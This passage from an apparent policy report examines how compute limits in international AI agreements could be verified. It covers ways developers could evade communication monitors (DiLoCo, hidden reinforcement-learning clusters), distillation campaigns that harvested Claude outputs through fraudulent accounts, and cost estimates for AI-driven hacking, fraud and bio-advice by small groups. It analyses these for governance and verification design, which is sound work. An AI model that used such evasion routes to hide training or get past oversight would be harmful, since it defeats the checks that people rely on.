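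One study found that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would make the training runs impractically slow. Text, image and video generation all stayed below that limit, although image generation came close, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own limit with DiLoCo, a method in which servers train separately and combine their results only occasionally. The servers synchronized every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run because each synchronization produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

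These results come from four older chips running small models. The monitoring software also ran on the developer's own machines, so a dishonest developer could easily have falsified the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better methods of distributed training might fit under the limit. They did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, which fine-tunes only a small fraction of a model's parameters, and they say the limit may not work against either.

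Even a secure version would not stop anyone from producing synthetic text, because it is meant to let inference continue. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that it cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. It also cannot show what someone later does with the output.

### Reinforcement learning under communication limits

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer argues in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* that such limits might barely slow reinforcement learning. Most of the computing goes into generating and scoring rollouts, which servers can do with little communication. A developer could generate the rollouts in monitored data centers, then update the parameters in a much smaller hidden one.

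Clymer's example assumes that 5 percent of a developer's computing is hidden. That would be hard to rule out, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of other countries' tanks and warheads were typically off by about 15 percent. The developer would still have to move new versions of the model into the watched servers and useful rollouts out of them. Clymer thinks existing prototypes are loose enough to make this feasible.

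Clymer thought stricter checks would probably defeat this strategy with current algorithms. Inspectors could confirm that the declared inference accounts for nearly all of the servers' computation or memory, have the servers' memory erased every few minutes, or rerun a sample of requests and compare the results far more precisely than current prototypes do. Clymer expected any one of these checks to keep working for at least a year, unless AI was already speeding up the search for better algorithms. Clymer was at first unsure whether governments could introduce such checks quickly, but in a later note in the same post called this feasible and expected prototypes of some of them within months.

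The stricter checks work against rollouts because a secret, constantly changing model produces them. They would be less effective against synthetic text and reasoning traces, which a developer can produce with a model that the agreement permits. Inspectors who reran the requests would get matching answers and correctly conclude that the declared model had written the data.

### Distillation through hosted models

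A company can also obtain training data from a competitor's model without having the model's parameters or the chips to run it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had done this with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. The companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mainly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using tools.

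The computation took place in the data centers that serve Claude, but the requests seemed to come from thousands of separate customers. Each account made only about 700 exchanges on average. The companies bought access through resellers, who spread the requests over Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

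Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for connections between accounts. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. Some shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. Request metadata pointed to particular employees of DeepSeek and Moonshot. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

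Nobody could have found these campaigns by counting chips. If an exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output on average, 16 million exchanges came to 32 billion tokens, which one H100 could generate in about a year at the rate in the worked example. Claude probably needs more computing power per token than the example assumes, but the total would still be tiny for a company that had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025.

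The campaigns had grown considerably by the time of Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Under the same assumptions, that peak would have occupied about 70 H100s. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Adding up usage by customer would have been misleading even if Anthropic had known which accounts belonged together, because several companies were using the same accounts.

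Some of the data came from people who did not know they were producing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people see the campaigns. The US government has made similar accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) write in a joint advisory on distillation that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and spread their requests so that no single provider would see the whole campaign. The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see.

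Because the computing was concentrated at the provider, the provider could respond. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures reduced the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes them as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Such measures work only if other providers adopt them too. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill the cyberattack skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. It turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections its staff considered weaker. Nobody can restrict how people use the outputs of an open-weight model they run on their own chips.

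### Whether the data is harmless until someone trains on it

Defenders of large-scale monitoring can answer that training data does no damage until someone trains a model on it, and that inspectors can look for the training run instead. This is a good answer for the largest models. Arcee trained its model on 17 trillion tokens. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on that much text would take 16 H100s about 25 years, so a developer would need a large cluster no matter where the data came from.

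A stockpile of data also wouldn't save much time in such a project. A state could spend two years secretly generating a trillion tokens on 16 chips, then use 10,000 H100s to train a model with 50 billion active parameters on that data in about 21 hours. But the same H100s could have generated the data in 28 hours. Knowing which data to generate would probably help more, since finding out can take many trials, such as Hugging Face's 90 experiments.

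The answer is much weaker for fine-tuning. Suppose a group fine-tuned an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters on all 32 billion tokens from the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. One pass through the data would take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or ten days on 16 H100s. MIRI's draft would allow that many chips to go unmonitored. Many groups would need less data. Anthropic found in its own research that fewer exchanges than these companies collected can improve a model significantly. It also found that distillation can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. The fine-tuned model does not inherit the safeguards of the model that produced the exchanges.

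Reinforcement learning also weakens the answer, because the data is produced during the training run. If Clymer is right, the step that inspectors would recognize as training may be a small part of the work and may happen somewhere they do not know about.

An agreement could close part of the gap by counting the computation used to generate data toward a model's training total. Developers who report honestly could follow this rule if they kept records of where their data came from. The rule would be harder to apply to a company like SenseTime, which bought conversations that others had already paid to generate.

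## Misuse by individuals and small groups

A criminal gang or a lone extremist will not train a frontier model or run a million agents. An agreement to monitor only large data centers would miss them, so its drafters need to know how much damage someone could do with a few chips. Fraud and propaganda need almost no computing power. Serious hacking needs more, but a small group could still rent enough. Advice on a biological weapon would need very little, if models are good enough to give it.

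### Fraud and disinformation campaigns

The most detailed estimate for common kinds of misuse comes from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND position paper. Puri first measured how fast capable models are shrinking, using results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each model's score was its average on six tests, covering mathematics, science, following instructions and other skills. To estimate the size needed to beat a given score by a given date, Puri took all the models that had done so and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. The best model on the leaderboard scored 52 percent. The size needed to score 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

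Puri concedes that developers may have tuned their models to do well on such tests. But the trend fits Epoch AI's finding that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models by about a year or less.

Puri then estimated how much computing four harmful campaigns would need, basing most of them on real cases. In the first simulation, a model writes about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees. It is based on a 2015 fraud in which criminals posing as employees tricked the US company Ubiquiti into transferring more than $46 million. The second copies a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union. The third produces about 100,000 fake nude images of the kind that extortionists use. In the fourth, a model holds a phone conversation in a cloned voice, so it must transcribe what the victim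 says, write a reply and speak it within a second or two.

Puri estimated the computation needed for each step by running small models on a V100, a data center chip that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, and measuring the arithmetic and memory traffic for each image, passage of text and stretch of audio. Puri then repeated the estimate for each campaign with randomly chosen assumptions, such as the number and length of the texts and the size of the model. Finally, Puri widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for steps missing from the simulation and for more efficient software.

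A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could supply the computing power for a large part of the estimated range for each of the four campaigns. Ten V100s exceeded even the highest estimate for all four. Puri writes that such a cluster costs a few thousand dollars second-hand. Ten V100s do about as much 16-bit arithmetic as 1.3 H100s, so MIRI's draft limit of 16 H100-equivalents would permit a cluster about twelve times as powerful.

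The formula for tokens per second gives a similar result. Under Puri's assumptions, a model with 2 to 30 billion parameters writes between 2.5 and 10 million tokens of posts for the referendum campaign. One H100 at 10 percent utilization would take between two minutes and two hours to generate them.

All of this assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can perform these tasks, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully proved. The evidence is good for some of the skills involved. In studies that Puri cites, an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and people could tell fake images or voices made by small models from real ones only about 60 percent of the time. The evidence for phishing is more indirect because it comes from Claude 3.5, a larger closed model. Open models of about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken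 it in a ranking based on users' preferences.

The simulations also leave out much of what makes these crimes difficult. In the one based on Ubiquiti, the criminals already control company email accounts, and the voice simulation does not count the computing needed to adapt a model to a particular person's voice. People carried out the Ubiquiti fraud and the referendum campaign before today's language models existed. AI reduces the labor such campaigns require, but a shortage of computing power never prevented them.

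### Why a lower limit would not help

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. Puri argues that this would disrupt ordinary work, because five common business and research uses each need more computing than any of the campaigns.

Puri's own figures do not support so strong a claim. Puri estimates that screening emails for phishing in an organization of 1,000 people takes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a day, and that transcribing calls in a 20-person call center takes a tenth of that. The referendum campaign needs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>17</sup>, at two operations per parameter per token. The email estimate is too low because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails of 100 tokens each and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. With the correct total, screening takes about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which only matches the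 campaign's lowest estimate. Of the five uses, only training a system that recommends advertisements clearly needs more than the campaign, at 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

The practical conclusion still holds, because it requires only that some harmful and legitimate uses need similar amounts of computing. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations, about as much as the larger versions of the propaganda campaign. Any computing limit low enough to prevent the campaign would therefore also prevent this kind of biological research.

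These campaigns do real damage, but few people would count them among the gravest harms AI could cause. They therefore don't show whether the gravest harms require a lot of inference.

### Biological weapons

Puri notes that someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing power. That is certainly true if they used it for advice. Generating 10 million tokens of answers for one person over a year would take less than three hours on an H100 at 1,000 tokens per second, the speed in the earlier worked example.

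How much such advice would help is far less certain. Models have done very well on written tests. In 2025, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a set of practical questions in virology. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialties.

Laboratory results have been less striking. In mid-2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. It reported in 2026 that very few people in either group completed the full set, with no significant difference between the groups. The novices with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks, but this could have been chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test what trained biologists could do with the same models.

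Developers have taken precautions against this kind of misuse. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a danger. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

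Limited access to chips is unlikely to protect people, whether or not models can give decisive help in causing grave biological harm. If they can, a few hours on one chip is enough, and the premise that grave harms need large-scale inference is false for biology. If they can't, the obstacles are laboratory skill and access to materials, which more chips would do little to overcome. Memory requirements are a partial exception, because they could keep the largest models off small clusters for a while.

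### Hacking with few resources

Hacking is easier to study because researchers can let an agent attempt a whole attack on a test network. AISI built one such test, The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

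Eight months later, two OpenAI models did much better on a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both models captured the network in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it. Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

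That $50 price gives a rough idea of the hardware the attack needed. SemiAnalysis puts the rental price of a B300 at $4.25 an hour, so $50 rents one for about 12 hours. If OpenAI's price covers its costs, the attack used no more B300 time than that. A cluster of seven B300s, roughly 16 H100-equivalents, could then run about 400 such attacks a month. A small group could easily afford the chips, but it would not have GPT-6.2 Astra's parameters, because OpenAI has not released them.

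Searching for flaws is also cheap. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using AI models on its own systems, reports that a month's search across nine organizations cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £1,400 each. The account also says that the organizations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

The cost of a single run can be misleading, because most runs may fail. The security company Irregular therefore divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In tests it ran alongside AISI, most of its hard challenges cost up to $20 per run, and a few approached $100. At $20 per run, a challenge that agents solve once in ten attempts costs $200 per success. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once agents spend most of their extra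 tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

AI has not improved equally at finding software flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), mainly in turning known flaws into working attacks. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations in May 2026 exceeded the 2025 level by 262 percent, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, so the increase may partly reflect spending. According to AISLE, a security startup, a few small open models also spotted some of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. When the maintainers of curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs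 in the world, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI points out that many defenders can search for flaws in parallel. This gives defenders a reason to use a lot of computing power. They need to find every serious flaw in their systems, whereas an attacker may need only one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking programs with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

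The NCSC also reports that such attacks have so far exploited only familiar kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. The programs search more quickly and thoroughly than people do and cost little to run at scale, but they make so much noise that defenders can easily detect them. Future versions may be harder to detect.

Open models have been weaker than closed ones at the most demanding parts of hacking. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, released in January 2026, that found it competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. AISI has since warned that open models could soon match the hacking skills of Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If the gap of six to seven months in cyber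 skills persists, small groups could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027.

An attack can also do far more damage without needing more computing power. Besides The Last Ones, AISI built Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that an agent can capture in seven steps. AISI at first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete it, but by June Epoch AI was citing three successes in ten attempts. Disrupting a real power station would endanger more people than stealing a company's files, but would not necessarily take more tokens.

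### Ord's case that open weights matter less

One argument is that small groups will fall behind even if they can download excellent models. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers a future in which developers improve performance mostly by using more inference for each task, while the models change little. Someone who steals or downloads a model would then avoid the cost of training it but still have to pay for all the inference. Ord concluded that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users and less dangerous.

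In a later, more cautious version of the paper, Ord says that open-weight models would matter only "somewhat" less, and makes an exception for people who need a model for only a few tasks, such as seeking information about weapons.

The exception is important, as Ord's own rule of thumb from the first version shows:

effective training, in factors of ten = actual training, in factors of ten + 0.7 × extra inference, in factors of ten

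By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 27 times as much inference to match the leading model. A task that costs $3 with the leading model would cost about $80 with the weaker one, at the same price per operation. A person with one task could afford that, unlike a company with a million such tasks a day. Ord's original argument therefore applies to a business or a large number of agents, but hardly at all to someone planning a single attack.

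Even for a single task, though, the rule holds only until the gains from extra inference level off.

### What hard problems cost

A recent test suggests that the best results need surprisingly little inference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a computer could check. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one, and a physicist from a neighboring field much longer. Five agents attempted each problem once, with web access and at their highest reasoning setting.

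| Model | Solved, of 50 | Tokens for all problems | Cost per problem | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 million | $2.33 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 million | $4.81 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 million | $1.90 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 million | $0.75 | $1.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 972 million | $6.23 | $14.84 |

The costs are at list prices. Chandra and colleagues actually paid less for GLM-5.3 because they used a subscription.

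The strongest model used the fewest tokens, while DeepSeek's open-weight model used 27 times as many and solved little more than half the problems. This counts against Ord's premise that top performance will require heavy inference, and the worry that a small group could make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. The comparison doesn't test either idea directly, because Chandra and colleagues did not vary each model's inference budget and ran the full set of problems only once.

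In the case of a group with its own server, the open models' strong performance with so little computing is more worrying. DeepSeek's model wrote 23 million tokens in total, which would take one H100 about two hours by the earlier formula, plus the time to read its inputs. The model fits on one eight-chip server and solved 25 problems without the web, nearly as many as with it, so a group could keep it offline and lose little performance.

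Such a group would lack a way to tell which half of the answers were right, whereas Chandra and colleagues had an answer key. They also stress that choosing a good problem and turning it into a calculation remain difficult for agents, and they expect more advanced problems to need greater resources. Their results therefore apply more to a group with a well-defined technical question than to one hoping for a scientific breakthrough.

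Costs in mathematics vary more. PutnamBench has 672 university competition problems, each of which a model must solve with a computer-checkable proof. According to *Beyond the Library* (2026), one system solved 94 percent at an average of $54 per problem. Another solved 86 percent with a budget of up to ten days on one H20 chip per problem, worth about $168. *h1* (2026) cites a system whose entire campaign cost $294, or 44 cents per problem. Even at ten days per problem, a group with 107 H20s, which count as 16 H100-equivalents, could attempt ten problems a day.

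### Performance against token budget

Giving the same model different token budgets is a better test of Ord's argument. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that on hacking tasks, each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8 percent of tasks required more than 10 million tokens. At the maximum of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

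Progress of this kind gets expensive quickly. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. If the pattern continued, reaching 55 percent would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens, which would cost about $250 at the average price per token in AISI's tests. The increase would be a minor expense for someone with one valuable target but prohibitive for someone attacking thousands.

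AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the result to other subjects. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. The best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that take about 14 hours with 50 million.

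AISI also finds that the tokens a task needs grow with the time a skilled person would take. It estimates thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The estimate for a week seems too high. AISI's fitted curves imply that tokens grow at most in proportion to human time, so a 40-hour week should need no more than 40 times as many as an hour, or tens to hundreds of millions. The difference affects cost less than it might seem, because agents mostly reread text they have already processed. DeepSeek's model used just over a billion tokens on the physics problems, at a cost of $37.

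Larger budgets did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when agents can check their work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, likewise found that the value of larger budgets and parallel attempts depends on the benchmark.

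Ord's exception for weapons is less alarming in biology than in hacking, because biological advice takes longer to test. A hacking agent gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked and can try again, whereas testing a model's suggested change to a laboratory procedure takes someone days or weeks of laboratory work. Longer reasoning may improve the advice, but someone still has to run the experiment.

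Better models can also make heavy inference unnecessary. Using only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest narrow hacking tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. Heavy inference gives its users an early lead on a task, but only until models that need less inference become widely available.

### How severity, attempts and computing are related

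Two simple formulas help to explain why computing power is a good guide to some kinds of misuse and a poor one to others:

computing needed = number of attempts × computing per attempt

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The number of attempts is the only factor that affects both the computing used and the expected harm. If someone makes more attempts of the same kind, both rise. But the harm from one success can range from a stolen password to an epidemic without a corresponding change in computing.

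The table applies the first formula to five cases. The advice and the emails are invented examples, and each network attack is assumed to cost as much as the fastest run on Zero Energy.

| Use | Attempts | Time on one H100 | H100s needed to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of technical advice to one person | 1 | 3 hours | 1 |
| The posts in the referendum campaign | 65,000 | 80 minutes | 1 |
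| Twenty fraudulent emails to each of 10 million people | 200 million | 2 years | 23 |
| One attack on a well-secured network | 1 | about a day | 1 |
| The same attack on 100,000 networks | 100,000 | about 300 years | 3,000 to 4,000 |

These numbers exclude the memory floor, which would often require a whole server. Even so, the number of victims is a poor guide to how much hardware is needed. Writing emails to 10 million people takes about two dozen chips because each email is short, while attacking 100,000 networks takes thousands of chips because each attack involves hours of work.

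A small group can also use repeated attempts to make up for a low chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At $50 each, they would cost $15,000, and 16 H100-equivalents could run them in less than a month. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time, and a defender who notices the first ten attacks may block the rest. In biology, each attempt could take months of laboratory work, so the number of attempts depends much more on people and materials than on chips.

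The attempts can come from different groups. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, notes that several parties may run the same agent in parallel without knowing of each other, which raises the chance that one of them finds a solution that breaks a critical constraint. If 300 groups each make one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same as if one group made all 300, but no group uses more than a day of one chip's time. Osogami gives this as one of several reasons not to regulate agents by their inference compute, and proposes instead to limit how many steps they may take without human involvement.

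Limits on large-scale computing are more effective against harms that grow with the number of attempts or the amount of activity. Puri accepts this for automated drone swarms and mass surveillance, and it also applies to an attempt to break into 100,000 networks at once. If organizations could fix the flaws within three days of the first attack, an attacker would need 30,000 to 40,000 H100s to reach all 100,000 networks in time, ten times as many as an attacker with a month.

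## Which chips are added together, and where a threshold is set

Attacking 100,000 networks within three days would take tens of thousands of H100s. An agreement on large-scale computing ought to cover such an attack, but whether it does depends on which chips officials add together. They could count the chips at one site, the chips one company owns, a cloud company's whole fleet, or the chips one customer uses across its suppliers. For the same operation, the total can range from 50 chips to more than 100,000.

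### One operation, six totals

Suppose the hypothetical government expands its influence campaign to 10,000 H100s, renting 50 chips in each of 200 data centers. Each data center has 3,000 chips. Twenty cloud companies run ten data centers each, and they lease their chips from four finance companies, each of which supplies five cloud companies. The government rents through 100 front companies to hide its identity. Each front company has one account for 100 chips, split evenly between two data centers.

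| Chips added together | Total | Government's chips in that total |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's chips at one site | 50 | 50 |
| One customer's account with one cloud company | 100 | 100 |
| All chips at one site | 3,000 | 50 |
| All chips one cloud company operates | 30,000 | 500 |
| All chips one finance company owns | 150,000 | 2,500 |
| All chips one actor controls, across suppliers | 10,000 | 10,000 |

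With a threshold of 1,000 chips, the data centers, cloud companies and finance companies would all exceed the limit even without the campaign. Only the last total measures the campaign. It is also the hardest to obtain, because officials would have to combine the rental records of 20 competing companies and discover that one government is behind 100 customers. The totals for owners and cloud companies are still useful because they show officials which few companies have those records.

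If the government kept its 10,000 chips in its own data center, it would hardly matter whether chips were counted by site, owner or user, because the total would be the same.

Counting chips by site is becoming less reliable, even when operators aren't trying to hide anything. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* that the cloud company WhiteFibre began selling access to two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster in October 2026. It did so because power, land and permits for large single sites are hard to get. According to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, the same pressures are spreading clusters of more than 100,000 chips over several data centers. A rule that counted each data center separately would underestimate the size of all these clusters.

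### RAND's definition: thousands of chips under one controller

Baker and colleagues add together the chips that a single entity controls, even if the chips are in many places. They call the total a large-scale cluster if it can do as much computing as several thousand top chips. They concede that it is unusual to call scattered inference hardware one cluster and explain that they do so to keep the discussion short. But the choice also makes the government's 10,000 rented chips count as one large cluster.

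Deployment also counts as large-scale only if the chips run for several months. An amount of computing is large-scale if it would take thousands of chips several months, however many chips actually do it. If the lowest reading is 2,000 chips for three months, the threshold is 6,000 chip-months. The government's 10,000 chips would reach it in 18 days, and 100 chips would take five years. An 18-day campaign before an election would therefore count as a large amount of computing but not as a large-scale deployment, so a treaty would have to choose between the two tests.

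An operator could also stay under a threshold by breaking the rules in two ways at once. With a limit of 2,000 chips, someone might hide 1,500 in a secret data center and misuse another 1,500 in registered ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this. If inspectors searched for anything above 1,000 chips in each category, they would be looking for both groups of chips.

The threshold of "thousands" is meant to reflect how many chips are needed to develop a model near the frontier, usually over several months. Baker and colleagues worried that a much higher number might miss future models of this kind and that a much lower one would cover consumer hardware. They add that governments might find a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips practical, since frontier development was already close to that scale in early 2025.

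Baker and colleagues deliberately avoid tying the definition to the leading chips of 2025, because hardware that is industrial today may later become consumer hardware. As chips improve, "thousands of high-end chips" will mean more and more computing, so a dangerous use that needs 3,000 chips today could drop out of the definition within a few years. They accept this, and think it is probably impossible to keep preventing violations that need only a fixed amount of computing. They therefore want verification to reveal new capabilities early enough for people to prepare defenses before those capabilities spread.

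### Whether RAND's methods could reach small deployments

Baker and colleagues doubt that a deployment must be large to be dangerous, but they leave small deployments out of their scope. They think two of their six layers of verification might still work on small deployments: security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips run, and network taps, which intercept the data chips exchange. Developers could encrypt a model so that only chips with the security features could decrypt it, and inspectors could then confirm that no copy was running anywhere else.

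The other four layers work less well at small scale. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work depend on someone talking or making a mistake, which is less likely in a small deployment because it needs few people. The remaining layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, to check that a data center's declared work accounts for all its activity. A small deployment could fall within the margin of error. In a data center with 100,000 chips, an error of 1 percent is 1,000 chips, more than 60 times MIRI's limit for unmonitored sites.

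Even the two promising layers would protect only models that have stayed under control from the start. Nobody can encrypt an open-weight model again once thousands of people have downloaded it. The chip features also need to withstand a government that possesses the chips, and Baker and colleagues warn that countries might have to replace chips that cannot be made secure.

### MIRI's definition: 16 chips at one site or on one network

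MIRI's draft agreement adds up chips by their physical connections. A "covered chip cluster", which its owner must register and open to monitoring, originally meant any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives three ways in which chips can belong to the same cluster:

- They are in the same place.
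- The total bandwidth between their servers is more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Each of the 200 data centers in the government's campaign would be a covered cluster, because each has 3,000 chips. But registration would not make the campaign illegal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that people could keep using any model created before the agreement, including models above its limit for new training. They could also train such models further, with up to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. A registered site running millions of agents on an existing model would pass that check.

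To avoid registration, the government would have to spread its 10,000 H100s over 625 places with 16 chips each. Whether those would still be one cluster depends on what "perform workloads together" means. Chips training one model clearly do, but it is less clear whether chips do when they run agents that argue with different voters and share only a list of accounts. Baker and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it is based on who controls the chips, although proving control may be harder than measuring a network connection.

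### Why the two thresholds are so far apart

Even on the lowest reading, RAND's threshold is 125 times MIRI's. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about training:

chips needed = operations in the training run ÷ (chip speed × utilization × time)

At 40 percent utilization, 2,000 H100s can do about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. MIRI's draft prohibits new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach that limit. The calculation is correct if the chips run at their full 16-bit speed, or half their 8-bit speed, the whole time.

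| | RAND, lowest reading | MIRI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the training run | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 |
| Time available | 90 days | 730 days | 8 |
| Utilization | 40 percent | 100 percent | 2.5 |
| H100s | 2,000 | 16 | 125 |

MIRI wants to stop any new model that might come close to superintelligence. Since nobody knows how much training that takes, it set the limit below the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Baker and colleagues want governments to be able to oversee whatever the leading developers are building. These aims also explain the difference in time, since a state evading a worldwide halt might spend two years on a training run, but a company racing its competitors will not.

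MIRI also wanted a limit that ordinary people would never exceed by accident. Sixteen H100s are far more than a hobbyist owns, but MIRI admits it probably could not reliably monitor clusters that small. The draft also requires approval for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. By the same calculation, an unregistered cluster could pass that level in about a week.

Neither RAND's threshold nor MIRI's is based on the harm people could do by running a model. Earlier sections estimate that 10,000 fake accounts need about 13 chips and a million digital workers need about 67,000. RAND's threshold falls between these two figures and MIRI's is just above the first, but only by coincidence.

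MIRI's agreement would help with inference in one way, by restricting research on better algorithms. The number of chips needed for each use should then fall more slowly, so a limit of 16 chips would stay meaningful for longer. However, models released before the agreement would still be available.

### The US export rule of November 2026

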